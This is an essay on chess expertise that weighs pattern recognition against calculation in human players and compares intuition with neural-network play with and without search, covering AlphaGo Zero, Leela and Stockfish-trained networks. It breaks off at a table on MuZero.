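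Holding's other objections concerned playing rather than memory. He argued that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon answered that players can tell from a pawn structure where the other pieces belong, and that whole books have been written about pawn structures. Holding also argued that recognition could suggest only a first move, but Chase and Simon had already said that recognition continues during the search.

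A 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds is harder to dismiss. They showed players positions in which the pieces were arranged partly at random. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones, but they still found better moves. This advantage is hard to explain if skill consists of recognizing familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon reply that familiar patterns may appear as the player calculates, so a memory test on the original position misses them. That is possible, but after two or three plies most pieces are still on their original squares, so few new patterns will have formed. The advantage seems at least as likely to come from better calculation, or from general principles that apply to any arrangement.

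Holding's own theory centred on search, evaluation and general knowledge, but never specified how any of them worked. Later research supports part of his case for general knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar patterns cannot fully explain experts' advantage in memory. Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop stuck on the same colour of square as several of its own pawns. Two positions can share this weakness and look nothing alike, so a player who recognizes it is not recognizing a fixed group of pieces on fixed squares.

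### Memory and skill among beginners

Most of this research compares masters with much weaker players. A 2026 study by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues, *Cognitive foundations of chess performance in novice players*, instead tested 51 university students with six to 24 months of basic training. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports the study's method and results. The students saw 20 real and 20 random positions for five seconds each and reconstructed them. They also took general tests of working memory, planning, mental flexibility and rotating shapes in the mind.

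Even these students remembered real positions better than random ones. Their recall of real positions was the best predictor of their playing strength and explained 35 per cent of the variance in it, a correlation of about 0.59. Working memory also correlated with playing strength, but it did not reliably improve the prediction once the researchers took recall into account.

The study shows that memory for real positions is linked to skill from very early in training. Petrova also presents it as evidence that beginners rely more on recognizing patterns than on calculating, but the study doesn't establish this. None of its general tests measured how far the students could calculate in chess. The planning test, for instance, was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs. The students had no official ratings, so their playing strength was estimated from ten chess puzzles.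 Students who had trained for two years may also have been better at both recall and puzzles than those who had trained for six months, without one skill causing the other.

### Did the patterns come from earlier analysis?

The comparison between human intuition and a policy network depends heavily on one sentence in Chase and Simon's paper, where they wrote that what a player once worked out by slow, conscious reasoning is "now arrived at by fast, unconscious perceptual processing". If this is right, a master's intuition is amortized search, like the fast network that expert iteration trains on the results of slow search.

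Part of Chase and Simon's claim has good support. Recognition is certainly fast. According to Gobet, masters who saw a position for one second placed about 70 per cent of the pieces correctly. Recognition is probably unconscious too, at least in the sense that players cannot describe how they do it. But the experiment contains no evidence that the players had once reasoned their way to these patterns, because Chase and Simon tested each person at only one stage of skill and did not ask how they had learned. The claim comes from their introduction, where they cite a general theory of how people acquire skills.

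Players could have acquired the same patterns by looking at games. The CHREST program in the mirror-image experiment learned up to 70,000 patterns from grandmaster positions by inspecting groups of neighbouring pieces. It never played a game or tried a move, yet mirroring the positions still reduced its recall about as much as it reduced people's. Bilalić and colleagues (2010) likewise describe chunks and templates as the product of "extensive and focused exposure".

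People can learn this way too. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorize positions. Over 15 sessions, they remembered more and more pieces, in larger and larger chunks. They can't have been storing the results of their own chess analysis, because they had hardly done any.

Players may also learn patterns through instruction. A coach can point out a bad bishop or demonstrate the queen sacrifice on g8 in a few minutes, and the pupil then knows the pattern and the right move without having found either. Someone must have analysed the position originally, but not necessarily the pupil.

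Players also memorize openings, and many templates describe positions that arise from them. Chase and Simon's endgame results may reflect this. The master's lead over the class A player shrank from eight pieces in middle games to one in endgames, where little remains of the structures that come from the opening. He still missed about five pieces in endgames, so he had room to do better. But endgame positions are also more varied, so players would see each pattern less often whatever the source of their knowledge. The comparison involves only two people and five positions of each kind.

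The theory's own figures are consistent with players doing a good deal of analysis as they learn. At eight seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours to store, a tiny part of the ten years that Simon and Chase thought a master needs. Templates take longer, perhaps hours each, and Gobet and Simon think masters have several thousand. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours. Players may spend much of that time working out which moves suit which positions, but a memory test would not show whether they had.

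Recall tests can miss large improvements in how a player chooses moves. Gobet describes how Charness retested a man whose rating had risen from about 1600 to just over 2400 in nine years, enough by the rating formula to expect a 99 per cent score against his former self. His chunks had become larger, and he chose moves faster and considered fewer of them. But his recall had been almost perfect the first time, so the number of pieces he remembered could hardly increase.

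### How to tell the sources apart

A training experiment could separate the main possibilities. Researchers would give three groups of beginners the same positions for the same length of time. One group would memorize them, as Gobet and Jackson's participants did. Another would study a coach's explanation of the best move. The third would choose a move by calculation before learning the best one. Everyone would then take two tests on new positions, reconstructing some after seeing them for five seconds and choosing moves in others with almost no time to think.

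If all three groups did equally well on both tests, exposure alone would be enough. If they remembered positions equally well but the third group chose better moves, that group's own analysis would have added something that recall does not measure. If the second and third groups did equally well and better than the first, it would mean that learners need to know the right move but don't have to find it themselves. A few weeks of training could not reproduce ten years of study, but it would test the step that Chase and Simon took for granted.

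Researchers could study experienced players using records of their past games and study. Suppose a player has met two types of position equally often but has analysed only one in depth. If quick judgment depends on stored analysis, the player should judge that type better, but if it depends on exposure alone, there should be no difference. To test the role of memorized openings, researchers could use games that start with the back-row pieces in a shuffled order. Players who depend on opening knowledge should lose much of their advantage early in these games and recover it as more familiar structures appear.

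## Time limits and game records: how good fast play is

Chunk theory also predicts that strong players should lose little when they have to move quickly, because it attributes most of their skill to recognition, which takes about a second. Following a line of moves usually takes longer, so less thinking time should weaken their play a lot if their skill comes mostly from calculation. Chess players compete at several speeds, so researchers can test the prediction on ordinary game records as well as in experiments.

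Fast play leaves less time for looking ahead but does not prevent it, which weakens the argument. Five seconds is enough to work through the three plies of the queen sacrifice on g8. An average time per move also doesn't show how players divide their time. In speed chess each player typically has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds a move over 40 moves. Someone who plays 25 obvious moves in two seconds each has nearly 17 seconds for each of the other 15.

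Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, point out that speed players take considerable time over key moves and play the rest very quickly. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, report that Chang and Lane's earlier analysis of speed games showed players sometimes spending more than a minute and a half on one move, and stronger players searching more than weaker ones even at this pace.

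### Strong players in a hurry

Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein (the psychologist who studied fire commanders) and Beth Crandall published an early test of fast play in 1988. They compared games played at about five seconds a move with games played at about 120 seconds a move. According to Chassy and colleagues, masters maintained the quality of their moves at the faster speed, but class B players did not.

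This is weaker support for recognition than it looks. Two grandmasters judged the moves by opinion, and at normal speed their judgments did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are at least 400 rating points weaker. A measure that misses such a large difference could easily miss a drop in quality when masters play fast. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst raised this objection in 2003, according to Gobet's reply to them, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*.

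In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon analysed matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played a whole national team at once, on four to eight boards. If three minutes a move is normal, dividing that time among the boards would have left him an average of 22 to 45 seconds a move. His results corresponded to a rating only slightly below his usual one, and Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition mattered more than look-ahead.

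The word "slightly" is open to dispute, because the drop was about 100 points, enough to take the best player in the world down to around tenth place. Under the rating formula, a player rated 100 points below an opponent has an expected score of 36 per cent. The results also varied widely. After adding four more matches, Gobet gives a median performance of 2682, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. Half a minute is also long enough to calculate a good deal, particularly for a player who already knows which lines matter.

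In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied many more players. He reasoned that if fast processes account for most differences in skill, players' results in blitz, which allows five minutes for the whole game, should closely match their ordinary ratings. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time.

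A high correlation shows that the same people do well at both speeds, but it shows little about how well anyone plays. If every player became 300 points weaker at blitz, the correlation would be perfect. A high correlation also doesn't show that the skill common to both speeds is recognition, because someone who calculates accurately with plenty of time may also calculate accurately in a few seconds.

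Burns's second test is more informative. If search contributes to the differences between players, removing most of it should narrow those differences, and it did. The effect was smaller among stronger players, as he had predicted. He took this as a sign that stronger players depend more on fast processes. That is reasonable, but they may also be better at searching quickly, as the strongest players were in Connors and colleagues' experiment.

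### Blunders in grandmaster games

Chabris and Hearst wanted a more objective measure of quality than the opinion of two grandmasters. They used games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played one another in rapid games, averaging under 30 seconds a move, and in blindfold games, played at about the same speed but without seeing the position. For comparison, they collected classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They checked the moves with a strong chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice.

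The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The classical rate was reliably lower than the other two, which did not differ reliably. The pattern held under stricter definitions of a blunder, up to a loss of nine pawns. Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality at rapid speed "definite and substantial" and argued that search matters more than Chase and Simon or Gobet and Simon had allowed.

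Gobet replied that the same figures could support recognition as the basis of skill. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time, yet blunders rose by only 36.5 per cent. That increase was 0.183 percentage points as a share of all moves, or about one extra blunder every 14 games for a player making 40 moves a game. Gobet argued that if search were the key to skill, looking at a sixth as many positions should have caused far more blunders.

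That last step is doubtful, because search gives diminishing returns. A player who considers three moves in each position loses less than two plies of depth when the time falls to a sixth. The Hex experiments give a rough idea of the effect on results. Anthony and colleagues' unguided search, which had no learned judgment, gained only about 40 rating points when its trials were doubled. A sixfold cut is about 2.6 halvings, so if each halving lowered its rating by the same amount, the program would lose a little over 100 points, about as much as Kasparov did. Hex is a different game, and the estimate extrapolates far from a single measurement. Still, it shows that a player that depends entirely on search can lose little from a large cut in time.

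Chabris and Hearst's conclusion also has a gap, because recognition theories predict worse play with less time too. In those theories, recognition guides the search throughout. When Gobet's SEARCH model simulated a player of roughly grandmaster strength, it drew 62 per cent of the moves it considered from templates, 23 per cent from chunks and 15 per cent from general rules of thumb. With less time, such a player imagines fewer positions while searching and therefore recognizes fewer patterns.

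The data also have problems. Gobet points out that the statistical test treated blunders as independent, although one mistake often leads to another and a few players may have made most of the blunders. The program detected mainly gross tactical errors, while top players more often lose by accumulating small ones. The blindfold result is hard to interpret because players who cannot see the board may choose safer positions.

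The Monaco games establish that even the best players blunder less when they have longer to think. Judging whether the improvement is large would require knowing how often weaker players blunder, which Gobet notes nobody had measured. If players rated 200 points lower made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, then by this measure rapid play would lower a grandmaster's accuracy by the equivalent of about 200 rating points. Even that would not show whether the decline came from worse search or worse recognition.

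### First choices and longer thought

Another approach is to ask the same player for a move twice, early on and again after more thought. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) did this in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*. They used tactical problems that had a clear best move, and compared the player's early preference with the final choice using a chess program. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly with extra thought, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

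Players had up to five minutes per problem. According to Chassy and colleagues, the quality of the first move a player mentioned accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variance in skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2 per cent. Stronger players therefore tended to have better first ideas, but skill was more closely related to the quality of their final choices. Chassy and colleagues object that players usually spend a couple of minutes orienting themselves before they propose anything, so the first move mentioned is not really a snap judgment. If so, the experiment probably underestimates how much thinking adds to a player's immediate impression.

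In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) set a stricter time limit. They gave 34 players four positions, two tactical and two calling for a long-term plan. Players had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and choose a final move. Two grandmasters scored the moves from 1 to 5 with the help of a chess program.

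The researchers tested a rule called Take-the-First, which says that experts think of good options before bad ones, and so do well to generate only a few and choose the first. The ten strongest players, with an average rating of 2506, partly fit the rule. Their first candidate move was better than their second and third, and their fast moves were as good as their final ones. The two weaker groups, averaging 2227 and 1659, chose better moves with more time. Although the rule predicts that experts generate few options, the strongest group listed the most candidates, but this difference was not reliable.

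The experiment is too small to show that masters gain nothing from thinking longer, since ten players and four positions give only 40 fast decisions. The difference between the groups in how much they gained from extra time also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The even stronger players in Monaco made about two fewer blunders per 1,000 moves when they had more time, an improvement too small for 40 decisions to detect.

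Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players from the German Chess Association's mailing list, most of them weaker than the original masters. They used the same positions and time limits. Players finally chose the first move they thought of in only 37.3 per cent of cases, whereas earlier work on Take-the-First found that experts chose their first option more than 60 per cent of the time. The first move was not reliably better than the second, third or fourth.

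More time seems to have helped these players, especially with tactics. The average score for their moves rose from 2.22 to 3.11 in the tactical positions and from 2.41 to 2.75 in the strategic ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. Their other conclusion, that trusting the first move helps only highly skilled players, fits the results of both experiments better. But both experiments used the same four positions, so they cannot show how far that conclusion applies to chess in general.

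### Evaluating a position in five seconds

Chassy and colleagues used evaluation as their test of intuition because judging who is winning usually requires taking in the whole position, whereas a player can find a good move by noticing one part of the board. Evaluation is closer to what a value network does than to what a policy network does.

The researchers recruited 63 players, eight of whom were rated above 2700 at a time when only 39 people in the world had reached that level. Each player saw 56 positions from recent professional games, each for five seconds. After a position disappeared, the player rated it on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers left out positions with a king in check or in danger of mate. They measured error as the number of steps on the scale between the player's rating and a chess program's.

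| Group | Average rating | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2691 | 1.17 |

Rating explained 44 per cent of the variance in players' average error, a correlation of magnitude 0.66. Players rated 200 points higher had an average error about 0.14 steps smaller. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, so extra time does not explain their greater accuracy.

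The errors are surprisingly large. The test had eight positions for each of the seven evaluations, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have an average error of 1.71. Candidate masters, who are far stronger than most club players, did only slightly better. World-class players had an average error about a third lower than 1.71. Judgments made in five seconds clearly separate strong experts from weaker ones, but even the best players form only a rough impression in that time. Players were also less accurate when one side was clearly winning, as would happen if they were unsure and chose answers near the middle of the scale.

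Chassy and colleagues compared two theories of how the impression forms. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart held that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without first picking out its parts. In template theory, a player builds the whole from smaller patterns, which should take longer on a crowded board. The average error was 1.31 with about 16 pieces on the board and 1.50 with about 25, which favours template theory.

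The players may still have done some calculating. Chassy and colleagues argue that five seconds is too short to work through a list of explicit criteria, since just counting 24 pieces aloud would take longer. This rules out a slow checklist, but the players could still have briefly considered a capture and the reply to it. Chassy and colleagues also think that recognition and search almost always alternate during play, and that the evidence goes against Kahneman's picture, in which a fast system produces an answer first and a slow one operates if needed.

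### What another minute of thought is worth

In experiments like these, researchers fix the thinking time in advance. In a real game, players choose how long to think, and they tend to think longest about the hardest positions. A slow move in a game record may therefore be worse than a fast one even if the extra thought helped. Researchers need some way to tell how much extra thought helps in a given position.

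Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, worked this out with Stockfish for 12.5 million games on Lichess. For each position they found the move that Stockfish preferred after looking one ply ahead and the move it preferred after a search to depth 15, which is beyond grandmaster strength. They then used the deep search to score both moves:

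ΔU = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice)

U is the chance of winning, ignoring the clocks. Suppose the shallow search picks a move that turns out to give a 40 per cent chance, while the deep search finds one that gives 55 per cent. The benefit of further thought is then 0.15. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

The difference between a one-ply search and a deeper one can be large. In one example, the one-ply search suggests taking a pawn with the queen. The deeper search finds that this takes the queen away from its own king and allows a rook sacrifice followed by mate in five moves. Another queen move, which offers an exchange, prevents the attack.

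Players spent longer on positions where thinking improved their winning chances more, at all 11 time limits. When the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, the average time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, roughly 1 per cent of the starting clock in both cases. An even share of ten minutes over 40 moves is 15 seconds a move, so an extra 6.7 seconds is a substantial change. But it is a modest response to a benefit of 40 percentage points, which suggests that players often fail to notice when a position is critical.

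Nobody can know what thinking will reveal before doing it, which is a problem for this measure. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the quick evaluation of each leading move as uncertain. Suppose a quick look gives one move a 50 per cent chance of winning and another 48 per cent, and each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. Finding out which is really better would add about 4.7 percentage points to the chance of winning, on average. If the second move started at 20 per cent, finding out would add only about 0.1, because that move is very unlikely to turn out better than the first.

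This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It predicted thinking time even in positions where the actual benefit was zero, so players slowed down when the choice looked uncertain, whether or not they then changed their minds. The calculation still assumes some knowledge that players wouldn't have, because the researchers set each move's uncertainty by comparing its shallow and deep evaluations.

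Thinking also uses up clock time, and a player whose clock runs out loses. The researchers measured how much using time reduces the chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Using a given number of seconds reduces that chance more when the clock is low. A player who weighed this correctly against the benefit of thinking would spend more time as the benefit grew, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and the real players showed this pattern. However, even with the same time left and the same benefit from thinking, their pace depended on the time limit they started with, which an ideal player's would not.

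### Deciding when to think

Knowing when to stop and calculate is a different skill from having good first ideas. In a simplified example, two players with equally good quick judgment each make 40 moves and would get eight wrong on first impulse. Each has time to think hard about ten moves, and thinking always corrects a mistake. A player who picks the ten at random will catch two of the eight mistakes on average, leaving six. A player who senses which positions are dangerous catches all eight. A policy network used on its own does not choose when to calculate.

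Since confidence in the first move is a poor guide, players need other signs that a position needs more thought, such as two moves that look equally good or a king that has lost its defenders. Russek and colleagues note that players train themselves to spot critical positions, but their data don't show what cues players use or whether they estimate the benefit of thinking longer at all. Top players can spend far longer on a move than usual. *Science of Chess*, a column on chess.com, reports that Hikaru Nakamura spent just under 68 minutes on one move at the 2026 Candidates Tournament. At three minutes a move, that is enough time for nearly 23 moves.

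In the Lichess games, stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit of thinking longer more closely than weaker players did. The difference was modest but consistent, and it also appeared when the researchers replaced the one-ply search with a program trained to imitate weaker players. It therefore did not arise merely because strong players think more like Stockfish.

Comparisons across games have to account for how difficult the positions are. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found that a position's difficulty can predict the risk of a mistake better than the player's skill or the time available, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (2016). Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), avoided this problem by comparing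 the moves people played at different time limits in two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. Further thought was worth nothing in one position and 0.15 in the other, by the Stockfish measure.

Players with longer time limits chose better moves only in the second position. Weaker players gained the most. Stronger players improved too, but their moves were already quite good at the fastest setting. Weaker players also increased their thinking time the most when given longer limits. This seems to conflict with the larger study, where stronger players responded more to the benefit of thinking.

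The two results are compatible if the benefit of thinking depends on what a player already sees. The benefit is measured using Stockfish's shallow search, which is the same for everyone, even though players' first impressions differ. In the queen sacrifice on g8, the measured benefit is large because a shallow search would reject the winning move. A player who has never met the pattern can gain a lot by thinking. A player who knows it has little to gain, and can make the move at once and save the time for an unfamiliar position.

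## Playing strength of networks with and without search

Human players still have some chance to calculate under a time limit, but researchers can switch off a program's search completely, so that the network chooses each move from its output alone. The difference between the program's ratings with and without search shows how much the search contributes.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared playing strength with and without search in the original AlphaGo Zero paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). They used a version that had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. One player in their tournament used no search and always chose the move its network rated most probable. The other programs searched for five seconds a move.

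| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Switching off the search lowered the program's rating by 2,130 points. The rating formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. That figure depends on a chain of results against players of intermediate strength, and nobody could check it by playing the games.

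The network was much closer in strength to AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 with a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Fan was only 89 Elo points stronger, so the network would be expected to score about 37 per cent against it. With a single forward pass per move, the network nearly matched a program two years older that used search, but it had no chance against the program that combined the same network with search.

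That search was large, probably somewhat under 20,000 trials in five seconds. A smaller version of AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 trials in about 0.4 seconds, a rate of about 20,000 in five seconds, but the larger network was slower.

### Training a network on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues called their approach amortized planning because Stockfish did all its searching before the network played a game. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, which gave about 530 million positions, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each position and each legal move. Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score *c* into a percentage chance of winning:

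W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

A lead of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59, and a lead of three pawns gives 75. The networks were trained to predict which of 128 equal intervals on the scale from 0 to 100 contained this percentage.

They compared three prediction targets:

- **Action value.** The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's evaluation of that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the best.
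- **State value.** The network receives only a position. This is an ordinary value network, and the program uses it to compare the positions one ply away.
- **Behavioural cloning.** The network receives a position and predicts the move Stockfish would choose. This is a policy network, and it needs one forward pass per move.

Only the state-value method gives the network a future position as input. An action-value network runs about thirty times per move, but its input each time includes the present position rather than the one a candidate move would produce.

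Small networks trained on the three targets scored 83.3, 77.5 and 65.7 per cent on puzzles, respectively. Much of the difference came from the amount of data, since there were 15.3 billion action values but only 530 million examples for each of the other targets. An experiment with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this. Behavioural cloning also shares a weakness with the chosen-move targets in Hex, in that the network learns nothing about how good the other moves were.

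The main networks predicted action values and had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Ruoss and colleagues entered them in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela, with 400 games between each pair. AlphaZero and Leela each played in three forms: policy network only, value network only, and with a search of 400 trials per move.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
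| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | – | – | 2711 |

The largest network was 412 Elo points weaker than the Stockfish that had supplied its training data, so it could expect to score about 8.5 per cent against Stockfish. It came much closer on 10,000 Lichess puzzles that required finding every move of the solution, solving 95.4 per cent to Stockfish's 99.8. But it still failed 23 times as often, and a game gives a player dozens of chances to make a losing mistake.

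Stockfish can also play better than the evaluations it supplied for training. To produce those evaluations, it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. When it had 1.5 seconds for the whole position, about the same total time, its rating rose to 2935, presumably because it could spend more of that time on promising moves. Newer versions are stronger, and Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18.

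Larger networks might narrow the gap, but the results so far are not encouraging. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added 40. If every further doubling added 40 points, the network would need about 340 billion parameters to match the Stockfish it learned from. This estimate extrapolates from the uncertain gain of a single doubling, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether size alone would be enough.

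The network was not trained to rate a mate in three moves above a mate in five, because every forced mate counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning. It also had no memory of its previous moves, so in a completely won position it could start one winning plan, switch to another and sometimes let the win slip. To deal with this during games, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent. The network's rating of 2895 against people therefore includes a little help from search, though only in positions that were already won.

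### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

In the tournament, where the network and the Stockfish it had learned from faced the same opponents, the network was 412 points weaker. Comparing the network's 2895 rating with Stockfish's tournament rating would wrongly make the network look 184 points stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an engine rating list from April 2026 with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, and subtracting 2895 from either rating would be just as misleading.

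The ratings of two groups of players that rarely play each other can settle at very different levels. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong had a blitz rating of over 2700 with FIDE, over 2850 on Lichess and over 3200 on chess.com, according to Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026).

A network's rating can differ between fast and slow games. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives ratings from three Lichess pools for the Leela policy network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. The network was rated 2306 in bullet, the fastest of the three speeds, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. It does the same calculation at every speed, so apart from chance, only the opponents and their thinking time can explain the differences.

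Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why their network did so much worse against programs than against people. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and give the network more time to make a mistake. Programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. And few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups of ratings are only loosely connected. The researchers did not test which reason mattered most.

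Even the tournament ratings depend on a rating from outside the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues set their scale by assigning the largest network 2299, its Lichess rating against programs, and later researchers used the same network to set theirs. If 2299 is too high, the other ratings are too high by the same amount, but the differences between them don't change.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks "grandmaster-level" for similar reasons. The label is based on online blitz and tournaments between programs. Nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits, where a human opponent could think for several minutes about a move.

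### Leela's policy network in 2026

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) give newer figures for Leela without search in *Chessformer*. Their network has 191 million parameters and can adjust which squares it relates to each other according to the position. They trained it on games an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions for each move. As in expert iteration, the policy output learned to predict how the search had divided its trials.

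| Network | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network, policy only | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| New Leela network, value only | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Older Leela network, policy only | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network, value only | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

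The new policy network played somewhat better than the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues while using one fifty-sixth of the computation. Choosing moves by value instead of policy added 92 points for the new network and 72 for the older one, but took about twenty times as much computation. Leela Chess Zero's own comparison, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), put the advantage on puzzles at about 150 points. Looking at every position one ply ahead therefore helps, but adds only a small part of what a full search does.

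Monroe and colleagues did not enter the complete engine in this tournament, so their figures don't show how much weaker the new policy network is without search. For an earlier Leela network, Ruoss and colleagues found a gap of 566 rating points, with a search of only 400 trials. That policy network would be expected to score less than 4 per cent of the game points against the full program. AlphaGo Zero's gap was much larger, at 2,130 rating points, but its search was much longer, and Silver and colleagues note in their AlphaZero paper that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess compared with Go.

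A better network helps less when combined with search. The new policy network was 278 points stronger than the older one when both played without search, but it added only a little over 100 points to the complete engine. Draws may again explain some of this difference, but one would also expect a smaller gain if search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

Playing strength also depends heavily on how a program uses the policy network's probabilities to choose moves. Sandmann and colleagues rated their network at 2268 when it always played the most probable move, and at 1367 when it sampled moves at random according to their probabilities. If a network gives bad moves a total probability of 5 per cent in each position, a program that samples will play at least one bad move in 87 per cent of 40-move games, while a program that always plays the most probable move may play none.

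Predicting a search also differs slightly from playing without one. A search gives some trials to moves that only need checking, and a network trained to predict the search learns to give those moves some probability too. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the new Leela network further on games against itself without search, rewarding it for winning and penalizing it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. Their best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points, though the true gain is probably smaller because they picked this version from many. This closed little of a gap of hundreds of points, but the extra training was short, so the result doesn't show how much strength a network can gain this way.

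In another test they trained the network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Puzzles always contain a winning move, usually a forcing one, whereas most positions in a game do not, so a puzzle score is a poor substitute for a rating. In the earlier tournament, too, Leela's policy network and the network of Ruoss and colleagues had nearly equal ratings, 2292 and 2299, but solved 88.6 and 95.4 per cent of the puzzles respectively.

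### Exchanging training for search

These comparisons take the network as given, but Jones asked in 2021 how much extra training would make up for a smaller search. He trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with a search of 64 positions per move, then had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Until play was nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points.

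His rate of exchange on the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search, gives an estimate of what it would take to do without the search altogether. If training grows by a factor *k* and the network stays the same size, the search can shrink by a factor of 15^(log₁₀ k). To get from 64 positions to one,

15^(log₁₀ k) = 64, so log₁₀ k = log 64 / log 15 ≈ 1.54 and k ≈ 34.

With 34 times as much training, the network would play as well in a single forward pass as the original did with a 64-position search. With ten times as much, it would need to search only about four positions to play that well. At 500 points per tenfold increase in training, the 64-position search added about 770 points to the original network's strength, or about 128 per doubling of the search. Leela's 400-trial search added an average of about 65 points per doubling, on the compressed chess scale.

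The network would have to play many moves before the reduced search saved as much computation as the extra training used. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed some of Jones's results, puts the computation needed to search one position at about 4.1 million operations for one of his networks. Dropping from 64 positions to one would save roughly 260 million operations a move. If the original training took 10¹⁵ operations, the extra training would take 3.3 × 10¹⁶, and the savings would match that after about 128 million moves, or some three million full-length games. In practice, much of the extra training would probably go into a larger network, which would need more operations for each forward pass.

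The trade-off between training and search may differ in other games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) measured how AlphaZero-style programs improved with training on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about making lines. The rate of improvement was similar in both but different in Hex, perhaps because of the game or because Jones had varied the depth of his networks as well as their width. If the benefit of training varies by game, the amount of search that can replace it probably varies too, so the factor of 34 should not be applied to chess.

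### Does search help more in training or in play?

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the two uses of search in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the results of its moves instead of being given the rules. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, Sokoban, video games and the control of simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

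| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
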